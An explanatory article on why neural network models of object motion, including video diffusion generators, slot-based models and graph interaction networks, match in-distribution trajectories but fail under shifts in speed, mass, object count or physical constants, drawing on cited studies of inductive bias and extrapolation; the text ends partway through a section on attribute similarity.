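# Why learned models of object motion fit observed trajectories and fail in new physical situations

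## How a model learns to predict moving objects

A learned dynamics model is a neural network that predicts how things move. Researchers collect recordings, such as videos of colliding blocks or tables of planetary positions, and adjust the network's internal numbers (its parameters) until its predictions match the recordings, rather than programming in the equations of motion. *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics* (Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes NeuroAnimator, a 1998 system that learned to predict and control jointed bodies, as perhaps the first quantitative attempt. Learned models are appealing partly because a conventional simulator can take years to build, as *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues, 2020) notes. In robotics, a planner can also use a dynamics model to compare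 the likely results of several actions before the robot moves.

Many of these models reproduce motion like that in their training data almost perfectly but make large errors when the speeds, masses or number of objects differ from those in the training data. Understanding why requires knowing what the network computes and what its training optimizes.

### One ball on a track

A ball rolls along a straight, frictionless track at 2 metres per second. Its position x and velocity v determine its future motion, and together they make up its *state*. Recording the state (x, v) every tenth of a second, starting at x = 0, gives a sequence of states called a *trajectory*: (0, 2), (0.2, 2), (0.4, 2) and so on.

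The rule behind it is short: position changes at the rate v, and velocity does not change. Write z for the state, δ for the time between records, and F for the function that turns a state into its rate of change, here F(x, v) = (v, 0). Each state then follows from the one before:

z(t+1) = z(t) + δF(z(t))

where t counts the records. Numerical analysts call this an Euler step. For the rolling ball it is exact; for a ball that speeds up or slows down it is an approximation that improves as δ shrinks. The *governing law* is the rule that holds for every state, whether the ball moves at 2 metres per second or at 200.

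A *dynamics model* replaces F with a neural network. The network takes in the state and estimates its rate of change, and the same addition gives the predicted next state. (Some models output the next state directly.) To predict further ahead, one feeds each prediction back in as the next input. This process is called a *rollout*, and any error in one step becomes part of the input to the next.

### The training loss and teacher forcing

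Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is. The usual choice is the one-step squared error:

L = average over all recorded steps of | z(t+1) − z(t) − δF(z(t)) |²

Suppose an untrained network receives the state (0, 2) and outputs (1.5, 0). This puts the ball at 0.15 metres after one step. The recorded position is 0.2 metres, so the squared error is 0.05², or 0.0025. An optimisation algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the parameters by small amounts to lower the average error, up to 20 million times in the simulator of Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues.

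In this loss the input to F is always a true recorded state, never one of the network's own predictions. Machine-learning researchers call the practice *teacher forcing*, a term that Farenga and Manzoni (2026), in *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*, trace to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. They also show what it amounts to. Take δ out of the bracket and the loss becomes

L = δ² × average of | (z(t+1) − z(t))/δ − F(z(t)) |²

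which is ordinary curve fitting. For every recorded state there is an observed rate of change, and training pulls F towards it. The observed rate is an average over the step, so it differs a little from the true rate at the step's start. If a ball falls under gravity and δ is a tenth of a second, the gap is about half a metre per second. It shrinks in proportion to δ.

The loss is averaged over recorded states only. If every ball in the data moves at between 1 and 2 metres per second, the loss does not depend on what F outputs for a ball moving at 5 metres per second.

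The alternative to teacher forcing is to train on rollouts. The network starts from a recorded state and runs for several steps on its own predictions, and training penalises the error at each step. This prepares the network for its own mistakes, but it takes more computation because the optimiser must trace each error back through all the steps that led to it. Farenga and Manzoni prove, for a simple linear system, that the gradients used to train the network can vanish or explode exponentially as the number of steps grows.

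Some methods compromise between one-step and rollout training. Some researchers begin with one-step predictions and lengthen the rollouts as training proceeds. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues keep the one-step loss and add small random errors to the input velocities, so that training inputs resemble the slightly wrong inputs that a rollout produces. Farenga and Manzoni's method evaluates F at random points on the straight line between two consecutive recorded states. In their tests, it reduced errors more than tenfold compared with both teacher forcing and rollout training, with the same amount of computation as teacher forcing. Those tests used complete recorded states, which a model that works from video does not have.

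### Predicting whole frames

A single video frame shows where the ball is but not how fast it is going, so a model that works from video has to infer the state from several past frames. In the definition given in *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the model infers a hidden state from the history when observations are incomplete. The number of past time steps a model may use is its *context length*.

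The oldest video models work directly on pixels. PredRNN, a 2017 network that later papers still use as a baseline, keeps a feature map of the whole image and produces the next frame from it. A small colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, while the state of a ball in it takes only two, position and velocity, or four if the ball can move both horizontally and vertically. Most of the pixel error comes from things other than the motion, so a model that gets the background right scores well.

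In later designs, an encoder network compresses each frame into a short list of vectors, a second network predicts the list for the next frame, and a decoder turns the prediction back into an image. In many of these systems, each vector covers one square patch of a regular grid, so a single ball can be split across several vectors. Some recent models leave out the decoder. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026), for example, trains the encoder and predictor together. The predictor takes the last H compressed frames and predicts the next K one at a time, using its own earlier predictions as input. The error is the squared distance between each predicted vector and the encoding of the actual frame.

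Today's best-known video generators, including Sora, Kling and the open Wan models, are mostly large diffusion transformers, according to *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025). A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from corrupted clips, and it generates a new clip by starting from pure noise and removing it in stages. It may produce all the frames of a clip together, and then it need not compute anything that corresponds to the step from z(t) to z(t+1). *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) contrasts these generators with older world models, which typically have an explicit state. It also notes that a generated apple may fall because the model has learned dynamics or merely because of the words in the prompt.

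A video model is given little more than the frames and their order. To predict the motion of a ball, it must learn that there is a ball, that it is the same ball from one frame to the next, where it is, how fast it moves, what happens when it hits something, and how to draw the result.

### Predicting one vector per object

Slot models do part of that work by dividing the scene into objects before they predict anything. A *slot* is a vector that the encoder assigns to one object or to the background. The standard way to fill slots is slot attention, which *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced for single images.

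A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing one small region and its place in the picture. The slots begin as random vectors. Then the following steps run, three times over in the original experiments:

1. The module computes a matching score between every region and every slot.
2. For each region, a softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one across the slots. If a patch of the ball scores 3 with slot A and 1 with slot B, and there are no other slots, A gets 88 per cent of it and B gets 12.
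3. Each slot takes the average of the region features, weighted by its shares.
4. A small recurrent network, the same one for every slot, combines that average with the slot's old contents.

Because the shares must add up to one, a region that goes to A is lost to B, and over the rounds each slot tends to settle on a separate part of the picture. A decoder then draws each slot separately, as a small image with a transparency mask, and blends the drawings. Training minimises the difference between the blend and the original image, and needs no object labels. The narrowness of the slots and this region-by-region decoding together tend to make a slot settle on a whole ball rather than half of one, but they don't guarantee it.

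In a video, the ball has to stay in the same slot from frame to frame. SAVi, the video version of slot attention from *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (2021), does this by starting each frame from the previous frame's slots. One network predicts how the slots will change, and slot attention corrects the prediction using the new image.

*SlotFormer* (Wu, Dvornik and colleagues, 2022) adds a model of the dynamics to SAVi, which is first trained on the videos and then frozen. On OBJ3D, a set of synthetic videos in which a sphere rolls into standing objects, the input is six frames of six slots, or 36 vectors of 128 numbers each. The model adds a code for the time step to each vector. All slots in a frame get the same code, so they have no order among themselves. A transformer (a network in which every vector can use information from every other) processes all 36 vectors together,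 so it handles motion over time and influence between objects in one operation. The model uses the last six outputs to predict a correction to the current slots, which it adds to them to get the next six. This is the same addition as in the Euler step, but with six past time steps as input instead of one. To predict the following frame, the model drops the oldest slots, appends its own prediction and repeats the process. SAVi's decoder turns the predicted slots into images.

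Wu and colleagues train on ten-step rollouts instead of using teacher forcing, so that the network learns to cope with its own imperfect predictions. Their loss adds the squared error in the slots to the squared error in the decoded images. When they switched to teacher forcing, the error on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference between images, rose from 0.080 to 0.106. Shortening the context from six frames to three raised it to 0.093. *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024), a slot model for robot control, avoids teacher forcing for the same reason. Its transformer uses one kind of attention to follow each slot through time and another to relate the slots within a frame.

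A slot model's design assumes that a scene consists of separate things, sets an upper limit on how many there are, and applies a single set of rules to all of them. The model still has to learn which pixels belong together, where the position is stored among the 128 numbers, and how to get a velocity from the way those numbers change. Newer systems address that last problem. *MOSH-WM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps SAVi's frozen encoder and decoder but calculates a position-like quantity from the area each slot covers in the image, and a momentum-like quantity from how the position-like one changes between frames. *GOLeWM* (2026) instead learns slots and dynamics together, without reconstructing pixels.

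### Adding up effects between pairs

Graph models skip the images. The interaction network of Battaglia and colleagues takes a list of objects with their states and a list of relations between them, and treats the objects as the nodes of a graph and the relations as its edges. It contains two small networks. The first, f_R, computes the effect of one object on another. The second, f_O, updates an object:

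e(i→j) = f_R(o_i, o_j, r_ij)

v_j(t+1) = f_O(o_j, g_j, sum over i of e(i→j))

Here o_i and o_j are the states and fixed properties of objects i and j, r_ij describes their relation (for example, the stiffness of a spring), g_j is any outside influence such as gravity, and v_j is object j's velocity.

With three balls there are six ordered pairs, so f_R runs six times and outputs a list of 50 numbers for each pair. For ball A, the model adds the lists for B's and C's effects on A. Then f_O takes that sum with A's own velocity and properties and outputs A's next velocity, which the model uses to update A's position. The model uses the same f_R for every pair and the same f_O for every ball, and a sum can take any number of terms in any order, so a network trained on six balls can run on nine without any change. f_R also receives the difference between two objects' positions instead of the positions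 themselves, so moving the whole scene sideways doesn't change the predicted velocities.

The network was trained by teacher forcing to minimise the squared error in the next velocity. For each kind of system, the training data were a million one-step examples drawn from 2,000 simulated scenes of 1,000 steps each. Bouncing balls were an awkward case because each ball collided on fewer than one step in a hundred, and on all other steps the correct prediction was its current velocity. The network had to learn from those rare collisions that two balls affect each other only when they touch.

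This design receives exact positions, velocities, masses and sizes as inputs, along with the list of possible interactions and the strength of gravity. It has to learn only how large each effect is and how an object responds to it, which is close to what a physicist would mean by the law. Video hides some of these inputs. For example, two balls of different mass can look identical, so a model that works from frames can estimate their masses only from how they move.

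Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues applied the idea to water, sand and sticky "goop" by representing the material as thousands of particles. Their network receives each particle's last five velocities and links particles that lie within a fixed distance of each other, recomputing the links at every step. It passes information along the links over several rounds, so a push can affect particles beyond immediate neighbours. It then predicts each particle's acceleration, which an Euler step turns into a new velocity and position. *Learning Particle Dynamics Subject to Rigid Body Manipulations Using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) continues this line of work. *Learning Action-Conditional and Object-Centric Gaussian Splatting World Models for Rigid Objects* (2026) uses a transformer instead of a graph to predict how solid objects shift and turn as a robot's gripper moves among them. It also works from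 relative 3D positions, so the choice of origin doesn't affect its predictions.

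## Fitting trajectories versus learning the law behind them

Researchers usually first test a dynamics model on new recordings from the same simulator, with speeds, sizes and arrangements from the same ranges as the training data. These recordings are *in-distribution*, while recordings made under conditions that the training data did not cover are *out-of-distribution*. A model can be accurate on the first kind and very inaccurate on the second. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained video diffusion models on simulated clips of one ball moving at constant velocity. Each model received the first three frames of a new clip, which are enough to work out the velocity, and generated the rest. For speeds and sizes within the training ranges, a model with 310 million parameters and three million training clips had an average velocity error of 0.012,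 close to the 0.010 error from measuring velocity from pixels in the true videos. For speeds and sizes outside the training ranges, the error was 0.427.

"Overfitting" is an imprecise name for this failure because people use the word for at least four different faults, most of which an in-distribution test can miss.

### Four meanings of overfitting

In the textbook sense, a model overfits when it fits noise or accidents of the particular recordings, so that its error is much larger on new in-distribution data than on the training data. Kang and colleagues' model did not overfit in this sense, since its error on unseen clips was close to the smallest they could measure.

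"Overfitting" can also mean that a model stores its training examples and answers with the most similar one, which Kang and colleagues call *case-based generalisation*. A model that does this can get an excellent test score. If the stored speeds are 0.001 apart, copying the nearest one is wrong by at most 0.0005 anywhere in the range.

A model can also go wrong in a different way, by relying on a cue that happens to accompany the law. If every ball in a simulator has the same density, a model can judge from a ball's size how hard it will hit, and this will work on every training clip and every test clip from the same simulator.

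A model may also learn a rule that is approximately right, but only within the training range. A pendulum's acceleration is proportional to the sine of its angle. For swings of up to 10 degrees, the angle in radians is within about half a per cent of its sine, so a model trained on such swings can fit them closely by learning that acceleration is proportional to the angle itself. At 90 degrees, that rule gives an acceleration 57 per cent too large. The model has not learned the law, even though it uses the correct variable and does not copy stored examples.

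A low in-distribution test error is therefore good evidence that a model has not overfitted in the textbook sense, but weak evidence about anything else. Part of the confusion comes from the word "generalisation". Rowan (2026), in *From inverse problems to neural operators*, points out that machine-learning researchers usually use it to mean performance on unseen data statistically similar to the training data, while scientists expect a model to work wherever its assumptions hold. For example, an engineer can use a steel's stiffness to calculate the load on a beam without knowing how far the laboratory stretched the test piece to measure that stiffness.

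Conversely, a large trajectory error does not always mean that a model has failed to learn the law. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), removing small add-on networks from a video model raised its trajectory error 4.5-fold, mostly because the length that best fitted a hanging object's motion fell to 0.90 of the true length. The motion still passed all three levels of the paper's tests for the underlying law.

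### Which condition changed

"Out-of-distribution" means little unless you know which condition changed. Suppose the training data are short clips of one or two balls moving under Earth's gravity.

| Shift | Example | What a correct prediction requires |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Speed 2.5, after training on 1 to 2 and 3 to 4 | A smooth fit between known cases |
| Extrapolation | Speed 6, after training on 1 to 4 | A rule that continues correctly past the edge of the data |
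| New combinations | A large fast ball, after training on large slow and small fast ones | Separate effects for size and speed |
| More objects | Five balls instead of two | A rule that applies to each pair and adds up |
| Longer horizon | A rollout of 500 steps, after training on 30 | Errors that stay small when they feed back in |
| Changed physical constants | The Moon's gravity instead of Earth's | An estimate of the constant from the motion itself |

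Training conditions can be treated as points in space. Predicting a new condition is usually called *interpolation* if it lies inside their convex hull, the smallest region containing all the points and every straight line between them, and *extrapolation* if it lies outside. When Kang and colleagues left some pairs of starting speeds for two colliding balls out of training, errors were small for missing pairs inside the hull and large for those outside it. These models can also fail inside the hull, however, if the gap in the middle of the range is wide enough.

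Whether a new condition lies inside the training hull depends on the coordinates used to describe it. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network on the sine function between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. The average error on the new range was 155.9 per cent when the input was the raw number x, and 0.3 per cent when the same architecture was given sin x and cos x. In sin x and cos x coordinates, every point of the new range coincides with a point of the training range, so the network only had to interpolate.

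Adding training data improves a model's predictions more clearly for new combinations of familiar objects than for extrapolation. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues built scenes from four out of eight kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations. When a model trained on 6 combinations, human raters judged 67 per cent of its videos of unseen combinations physically wrong. With 60 training combinations, this fell to 10 per cent. The ability to predict unseen combinations correctly is called *combinatorial generalisation*. Human ratings are more subjective than velocity errors, but the contrast with out-of-range speeds is still clear. For those speeds, a hundredfold increase in clips reduced a mid-sized model's error only from 0.433 to 0.358, with no steady trend.

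Adding objects or lengthening the rollout doesn't necessarily push any single ball outside the training range at first. In a long rollout, though, errors can accumulate until the predicted state leaves that range and the model has to extrapolate. A change of gravity is worse for a model that sees only positions and velocities, because the same input leads to different motion on the Earth and on the Moon, and no function of that input alone can be right for both.

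### Why the training data do not settle the law

Return to the ball on the frictionless track, and suppose that every training speed lies between 1 and 4. The model receives the current speed v and predicts the speed one step later. Here are three rules it might learn:

- Keep v: the next speed is v.
- Clip v: the next speed is v if v lies between 1 and 4, but 1 if v is lower and 4 if v is higher.
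- Copy: the next speed is the nearest speed in the training set.

If the training speeds are closely spaced and include 4, all three rules fit the data and pass an in-distribution test. For a ball moving at speed 6, they predict speeds of 6, 4 and 4, so only the first is correct.

Trained networks do something like clipping. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, trained a network to predict a cannonball's path from launch speeds between 30 and 60. For a launch speed of 65, the prediction levelled off at the edge of the training range and the predicted shot fell short.

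The general argument has three premises.

1. The training recordings cover a limited region of states. The limit that matters is the region and not the number of recordings. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, trained models on systems that can settle into several different long-run behaviours, using data from only one of them. More data from the same region did not help, whereas data from both regions soon did.

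2. The network can represent many functions that agree on that region and differ elsewhere. Large networks can approximate practically any continuous function. For systems with several long-run behaviours, Göring and colleagues prove that if the model may be any smooth law, infinitely many candidates match the observed region exactly and still go wrong elsewhere by at least some fixed amount. Rowan shows the effect directly with ten networks that started from different random parameters. After training on the same noiseless data, they agreed inside the training region and tended to disagree outside it.

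3. The loss is equal, or nearly equal, for all these functions, because it averages over recorded states only. Holding back some recordings as a test does not help if they come from the same region. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes a training procedure as underspecified when it could return many models with similar held-out error. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) adds that the training objective underspecifies out-of-distribution performance by definition.

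Something besides the loss must therefore determine which function training produces. Researchers call this *inductive bias*, meaning whatever leads a learner to one function rather than others that fit the data equally well. It comes from the architecture, the choice of input variables, the random starting parameters and the optimisation algorithm. A model will predict correctly outside the training region only if its inductive bias favours a function that matches the law there.

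The "nearly" in the third premise matters, because two rules that differ slightly inside the training region might be distinguishable with enough data. Aguilar and colleagues work out how much is enough. Let ε be the typical difference between two rules over the training region, σ the size of the measurement noise and n the number of recordings. Whatever procedure one uses to choose between the rules, for at least one of them the chance of choosing correctly is no higher than

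Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. "Keep v" and "clip v" agree exactly between speeds 1 and 4, so ε is zero and the limit is Φ(0), or one half. A coin toss does as well, however many clips there are. If ε were 0.001 and σ 0.1, then 10,000 recordings would give a limit of 69 per cent, while a million would raise it so close to 100 per cent that the theorem would no longer restrict anything.

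Simulated data often contain no noise, so the theorem doesn't apply to many of these experiments. Even without noise, a wrong function can be hard to tell from the right one. For example, a certain polynomial stays within about 1 per cent of the sine function between −π and π. Aguilar and colleagues ran 300 trials using cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data, to choose between sine-based inputs and several alternatives. It selected the sine in 81.3 per cent of trials and a polynomial in the rest. Scoring the candidates on a narrow strip just outside the training range selected the sine every time.

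Experiments also show that inductive bias determines which of the solutions that fit the data a network learns. Göring and colleagues used the Duffing oscillator, in this case a system with two resting states, like a ball on a track with two dips. Their networks could learn both dips when the training data included both, so they had enough capacity. They then took 20 networks that already reproduced both dips and continued training them on data from one. The error for that dip hardly changed, but the error for the other rose about twentyfold. The loss did not penalise this change, and the optimiser drifted away from the correct solution even though it had started there.

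A second experiment changes the inputs instead. Aguilar and colleagues predicted the orbital periods of known exoplanets from their distance to the star and the star's mass. They trained on 1,881 planets orbiting at less than half the Earth–Sun distance and tested on 481 planets further out. A standard network had an error of 6.9 per cent within the training range and 79.0 per cent outside it. Kepler's third law is linear in the logarithms of these quantities, and a linear fit to the logarithms had errors of 4.2 per cent within the range and 3.8 per cent outside it. A network given the logarithms still had an error of 60.9 per cent outside the range, so the right variables were not enough without a model that extrapolates linearly.

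### When mass always follows size

A model can also go wrong while every single quantity stays in its usual range. Suppose two balls collide head-on without losing energy. The first ball's velocity afterwards is

v₁′ = ((m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and v₁ and v₂ the velocities before the collision.

In the simulator that Kang and colleagues used, all balls have the same density, so a model can infer mass from size. The balls are flat discs, so doubling the radius quadruples the mass. Suppose a ball of mass 1 moving at velocity 3 collides with a ball of twice its radius moving towards it at velocity −1. A model that infers mass from size uses m₂ = 4 and predicts that the first ball's velocity after the collision is (−3 × 3 + 8 × −1)/5 = −3.4. This method gives the correct result for every pair of balls in the training set.

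If the large ball is instead made of something lighter, so that its mass is also 1, the two balls swap velocities and the first leaves at −1. The prediction is off by 2.4, although both speeds and both sizes are familiar, because the combination of large and light is new. Xu and colleagues, whose theory of extrapolation comes next, describe spurious correlations in general as missing combinations, and give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

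Giving the model both mass and size, as Battaglia and colleagues did, does not ensure that it learns which one the motion depends on. If the two always vary together in training, a rule that uses size has the same training loss as a rule that uses mass.

### How ReLU networks extrapolate

For ReLU networks, a common class, the theory also predicts the shape of the learned function outside the training data. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into regions and computes a fixed linear formula, Wx + b, in each. Inside the training range, training puts the boundaries between regions where the target function bends. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network of twelve units to trace a circle and got a polygon with twelve corners, whose radius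 was off by up to 0.08. A straight piece of width h joining two points on a curve misses the curve by up to about h²/8 times the curve's second derivative. With enough small pieces, the error becomes too small to notice, which helps explain why in-distribution results can look perfect.

The network has no bends beyond the outermost boundary, so its output continues in a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the slope of the output approaches a constant along any straight line outwards from the origin, and that the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof covers two-layer networks trained with a squared-error loss in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random parameters and trains in infinitesimally small steps.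 In experiments with finite networks of various depths and widths, the output became almost perfectly straight soon after the inputs left the training range.

Suppose that air drag equals the square of the speed, and that a network has learned it from speeds between 1 and 4. At speed 4 the drag is 16 and the curve's slope is 8. If the network continues with that slope, it predicts 32 at speed 6, where the true value is 36, and 64 at speed 10, where the true value is 100. Consistent with this, *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) reports that ReLU networks extrapolated straight lines with much smaller errors than quadratic or cubic curves.

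The rule "keep v" is linear, so a ReLU network ought to have a good chance of learning it. Xu and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions, a network recovers a linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided that the training data extend in every direction from the origin. For a ball on a track, velocities from 1 to 4 cover only one of the two directions, while velocities from −4 to 4 would cover both. The condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so a network trained on one-sided data may still do well. In Xu and colleagues' tests, however, errors were much larger when some inputs were always positive or when one input never changed.

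Large video models fail even at constant velocity, about the easiest law there is, partly because they work on pixels rather than on v, so the function they have to learn is far from a straight line. Transformers also normally use layer normalisation throughout, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove, again for infinitely wide networks and on average over random starts, that a single such operation keeps the output below a fixed limit however extreme the input. In their experiments, plain ReLU networks continued the local trend, while networks with layer normalisation quickly levelled off. A network with a limit on its output cannot follow "keep v" at every speed, so at some point it has to do something like clipping.

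Ziomek and colleagues also show that this ceiling depends on how the network is trained. Some parameter settings reach the same minimal training loss but produce unbounded outputs. Gradient descent from a random start avoids them, so the optimiser is part of the inductive bias here too.

Straight-line extrapolation is one pattern among several, and each matches the law of motion only if the law happens to have that shape. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when their units resemble the target, such as tanh units for a tanh curve, and that networks with two layers of squaring units extrapolate a quadratic well while those with four do not. Rocha and colleagues measured growth on both sides for networks of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, although the behaviour of a single unit suggests growth on one side and flattening on the other. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case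 of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds quadratic rather than linear behaviour for test points close to the origin. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that far from the data many networks drift towards a constant, often the best guess possible without seeing the input.

One way to use the theory is to choose inputs so that the network only has to learn a linear function. Xu and colleagues trained graph models to predict the motion of bodies that attract each other by gravity. Given raw masses and positions, the models did poorly on unseen masses and distances. They extrapolated much better when given the gravitational term, mass times displacement divided by distance cubed, although this term can be computed from the raw inputs.

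### Identifiable and unidentifiable shifts

Some shifts are unfair tests of the models because the training data never varied the relevant quantity. No learner could find out what that quantity does, and a human physicist would fail too.

A puck sliding on a wooden board may meet different friction along the grain than across it. If every recording shows the puck moving along the grain, any value for the friction across the grain fits the data. *Identifiability Analysis of Linear Ordinary Differential Equation Systems with a Single Trajectory* (2021) studies this problem for linear laws in general, grouping together all those that produce the same trajectory from a given start. When a group contains more than one law, the trajectory is not enough to tell which one produced it. The light, large ball presents the same problem. Every training clip fits a rule based on size as well as it fits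 one based on mass, and if the model sees only the moments before the collision, the frames contain no information about the ball's mass.

The ball at speed 6 is different because the training clips do vary in speed, the speed stays constant in every one of them, and the opening frames of the test clip show that the speed is 6. The data do not guarantee that this pattern continues, since "clip v" remains logically possible. Identifying the law therefore requires an assumption, but a mild one: it is enough to assume that the law is a simple formula, or that it does not change at some arbitrary speed. Physicists routinely make this assumption. The objection therefore does not excuse a failure here, which reflects the model's inductive bias.

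Whether the data identify a law depends on what the learner assumes. Göring and colleagues prove a theorem about methods that build a law from a few terms in a fixed list. If the list contains the right terms, a single trajectory from one region generally determines the motion everywhere, including in regions with quite different long-run behaviour, except for certain special trajectories. If the list lacks a necessary term, the learned law may hold only near the data.

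Rowan draws a stricter conclusion, that a model generalises only if it has the same mathematical form as the process behind the data and the data identify its parameters. Identifiability alone is not enough, since a straight line fitted to a quadratic curve has a unique best slope and is still wrong. But requiring the same form seems too strong if taken literally. When Aguilar and colleagues gave a network periodic inputs whose frequency was wrong by 10 per cent, its out-of-range error was 0.258, less than half the 0.554 it had with raw inputs, though well above the 0.008 it had with the exact frequency. In the same study, however, giving the network correct periodic inputs for only some of four interacting coordinates worked worse than giving it none.

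The distinction also lets us measure how much of a failure is due to the model rather than to missing data. Rocha and colleagues built an artificial ripple pattern and tested models on its value at points far from the training data. A model that recovered the exact rule could have answered 56.3 per cent of these queries from the training data alone. Groups of neural networks got those queries wrong with high confidence.

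Of the shifts in the table, extrapolation in speed is identifiable under mild assumptions. Most new combinations are too, unless two properties always occur together in the training data. Clips of two balls are enough to determine how five balls move if forces act between pairs, but not if some force arises only when three balls are close together. Whether a changed constant is identifiable depends on what the model can observe. A single frame of a ball in mid-air doesn't reveal the strength of gravity, but three frames at equal intervals do, because the second difference of the heights gives the acceleration. Such observations helped the models in *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), whose parameters stayed fixed at test time. After training on single mechanisms in a grid world, they predicted unseen pairs of mechanisms with 31.6 per cent accuracy without observations of the new world, and with 69.3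 per cent after 256 observed transitions. When the unfamiliar element was the strength of a force on a moving point, accuracy rose only from 11.7 to 32.9 per cent.

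## Predicting by copying the nearest training example

Kang and colleagues concluded that their video models were generalising case by case and had not learned the laws of motion. Large out-of-range errors alone don't show this, since many wrong rules would also produce them. The researchers based their conclusion on further experiments in which they removed or changed part of the training data and observed how the generated motion changed.

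### The simulator and the error scores

The clips for the main experiments came from Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine. The simulated world was 10 units across, and each clip covered 3.2 seconds in 32 frames of 128 by 128 pixels. Each clip showed a ball moving horizontally at constant speed, two balls of different sizes colliding head-on without losing energy, or a ball with some horizontal speed falling under constant gravity. The training sets held 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips, with ball radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4. The out-of-range tests used smaller and larger balls (0.3 to 0.6 and 1.5 to 2.0), slower and faster ones (0 to 0.8 and 4.5 to 6), or balls with both size and speed out of range.

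The generator has two parts. A compression network, pretrained on ordinary images and videos and then kept frozen, turns each clip into a smaller array of numbers. A diffusion transformer, trained from scratch on the simulated clips, learns to produce that array from the first three frames. The transformers had 22.5, 89.5 or 310 million parameters, and a few runs used 456 million.

A program scores each generated clip by averaging the positions of each ball's coloured pixels to find its centre, calculating velocity from the change between frames, and comparing that velocity with the simulator's. The program's small errors on the true videos set a floor of 0.010 for constant speed, 0.012 for collisions and 0.021 for falling. Compressing and decompressing the true videos raises the constant-speed error only to 0.0105, so the compression network preserves the motion.

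The constant-speed errors mentioned earlier, 0.012 in range and 0.427 out of range, come from the 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million clips. The smallest model, trained on 30,000 clips, had an in-range error of 0.022. In all three motions, out-of-range errors were around ten times the in-range errors or worse, and neither more clips nor more parameters reduced them consistently. For constant speed, the 89.5-million-parameter model's out-of-range error fell to 0.328 with 300,000 clips but rose again with 3 million, and the 456-million-parameter model did no better.

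The scoring program measured speeds outside the training range about as accurately as those inside it, with an error of 0.0104 on true out-of-range videos. Kang and colleagues also gave the collision model the starting state as numbers or as a written description. In-range errors stayed about the same, while out-of-range errors rose slightly with numbers and considerably with text. So reading the speed from pixels doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, although a number outside the training range may be as unlike the network's training data as a picture of a very fast ball.

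### Missing speeds and mirrored clips

The next experiments used training sets of 200,000 clips of balls moving at constant speed, with a range of speeds left out. In one set, every ball moved either at 1.0 to 1.25 or at 3.75 to 4.0. When the opening frames showed a speed in between, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the two bands. With a narrower gap, the model got most of the missing speeds right. Including a few of the missing speeds, with the same number of clips, also helped a great deal. The error therefore depends on how far the test speed is from the training speeds, which would not happen if the model had learned that speed stays constant, as the law of inertia requires.

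The collision results look more favourable. These experiments left square blocks of starting-speed pairs out of the training data, and errors were large only for pairs outside the convex hull of that data. Inside the hull, errors stayed close to in-range levels even when the missing block was very large.

A model can cope with a large hole in the collision data but not with a wide gap in the constant-speed data, probably because the square hole removes only combinations of speeds. Each ball's speed still appears in training, paired with other speeds of its partner, while speeds in the constant-speed gap never appear.

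The mirrored-video test gives the most striking evidence for copying. The researchers trained one model on balls moving from left to right at speeds of 2.5 to 4, and another on the same clips with about half flipped horizontally at random. Both models then received opening frames of slower balls, at 1.0 to 2.5. The model trained without flips always kept the ball moving right, but often too fast. The model trained with flips sometimes made the ball reverse direction immediately after the opening frames. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had matched the opening frames to a mirrored clip.

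This explanation has a problem if the model measures similarity by velocity. A ball moving right at 1.0 differs by 1.5 from the nearest rightward training speed, 2.5, and by 3.5 from the nearest leftward one. A mirrored clip is therefore never the closest match, so the model must be using some other kind of similarity or choosing with some randomness. Another way to describe the result is that flipping turned a test beyond the edge of the data into a test inside a wide gap, between −2.5 and 2.5. The generated speed then moves to one side of the gap, as it did with the missing band, and occasionally to the wrong side.

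The other experiments also used random flipping by default, so reversals may account for some of the headline out-of-range error. If a ball should move at 0.5 but instead moves at 1.0 in the opposite direction, the error is 1.5, compared with 0.5 if it moves at 1.0 in the correct direction.

### Colour, size, speed and shape

To test which similarities matter if a model imitates similar clips, Kang and colleagues compared four attributes in pairs, using constant-speed motion. For colour against shape, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it opening frames of a blue ball or a red square. A correct prediction would keep both attributes, but in all 1,400 test clips the model kept the colour and changed the shape, turning blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls.

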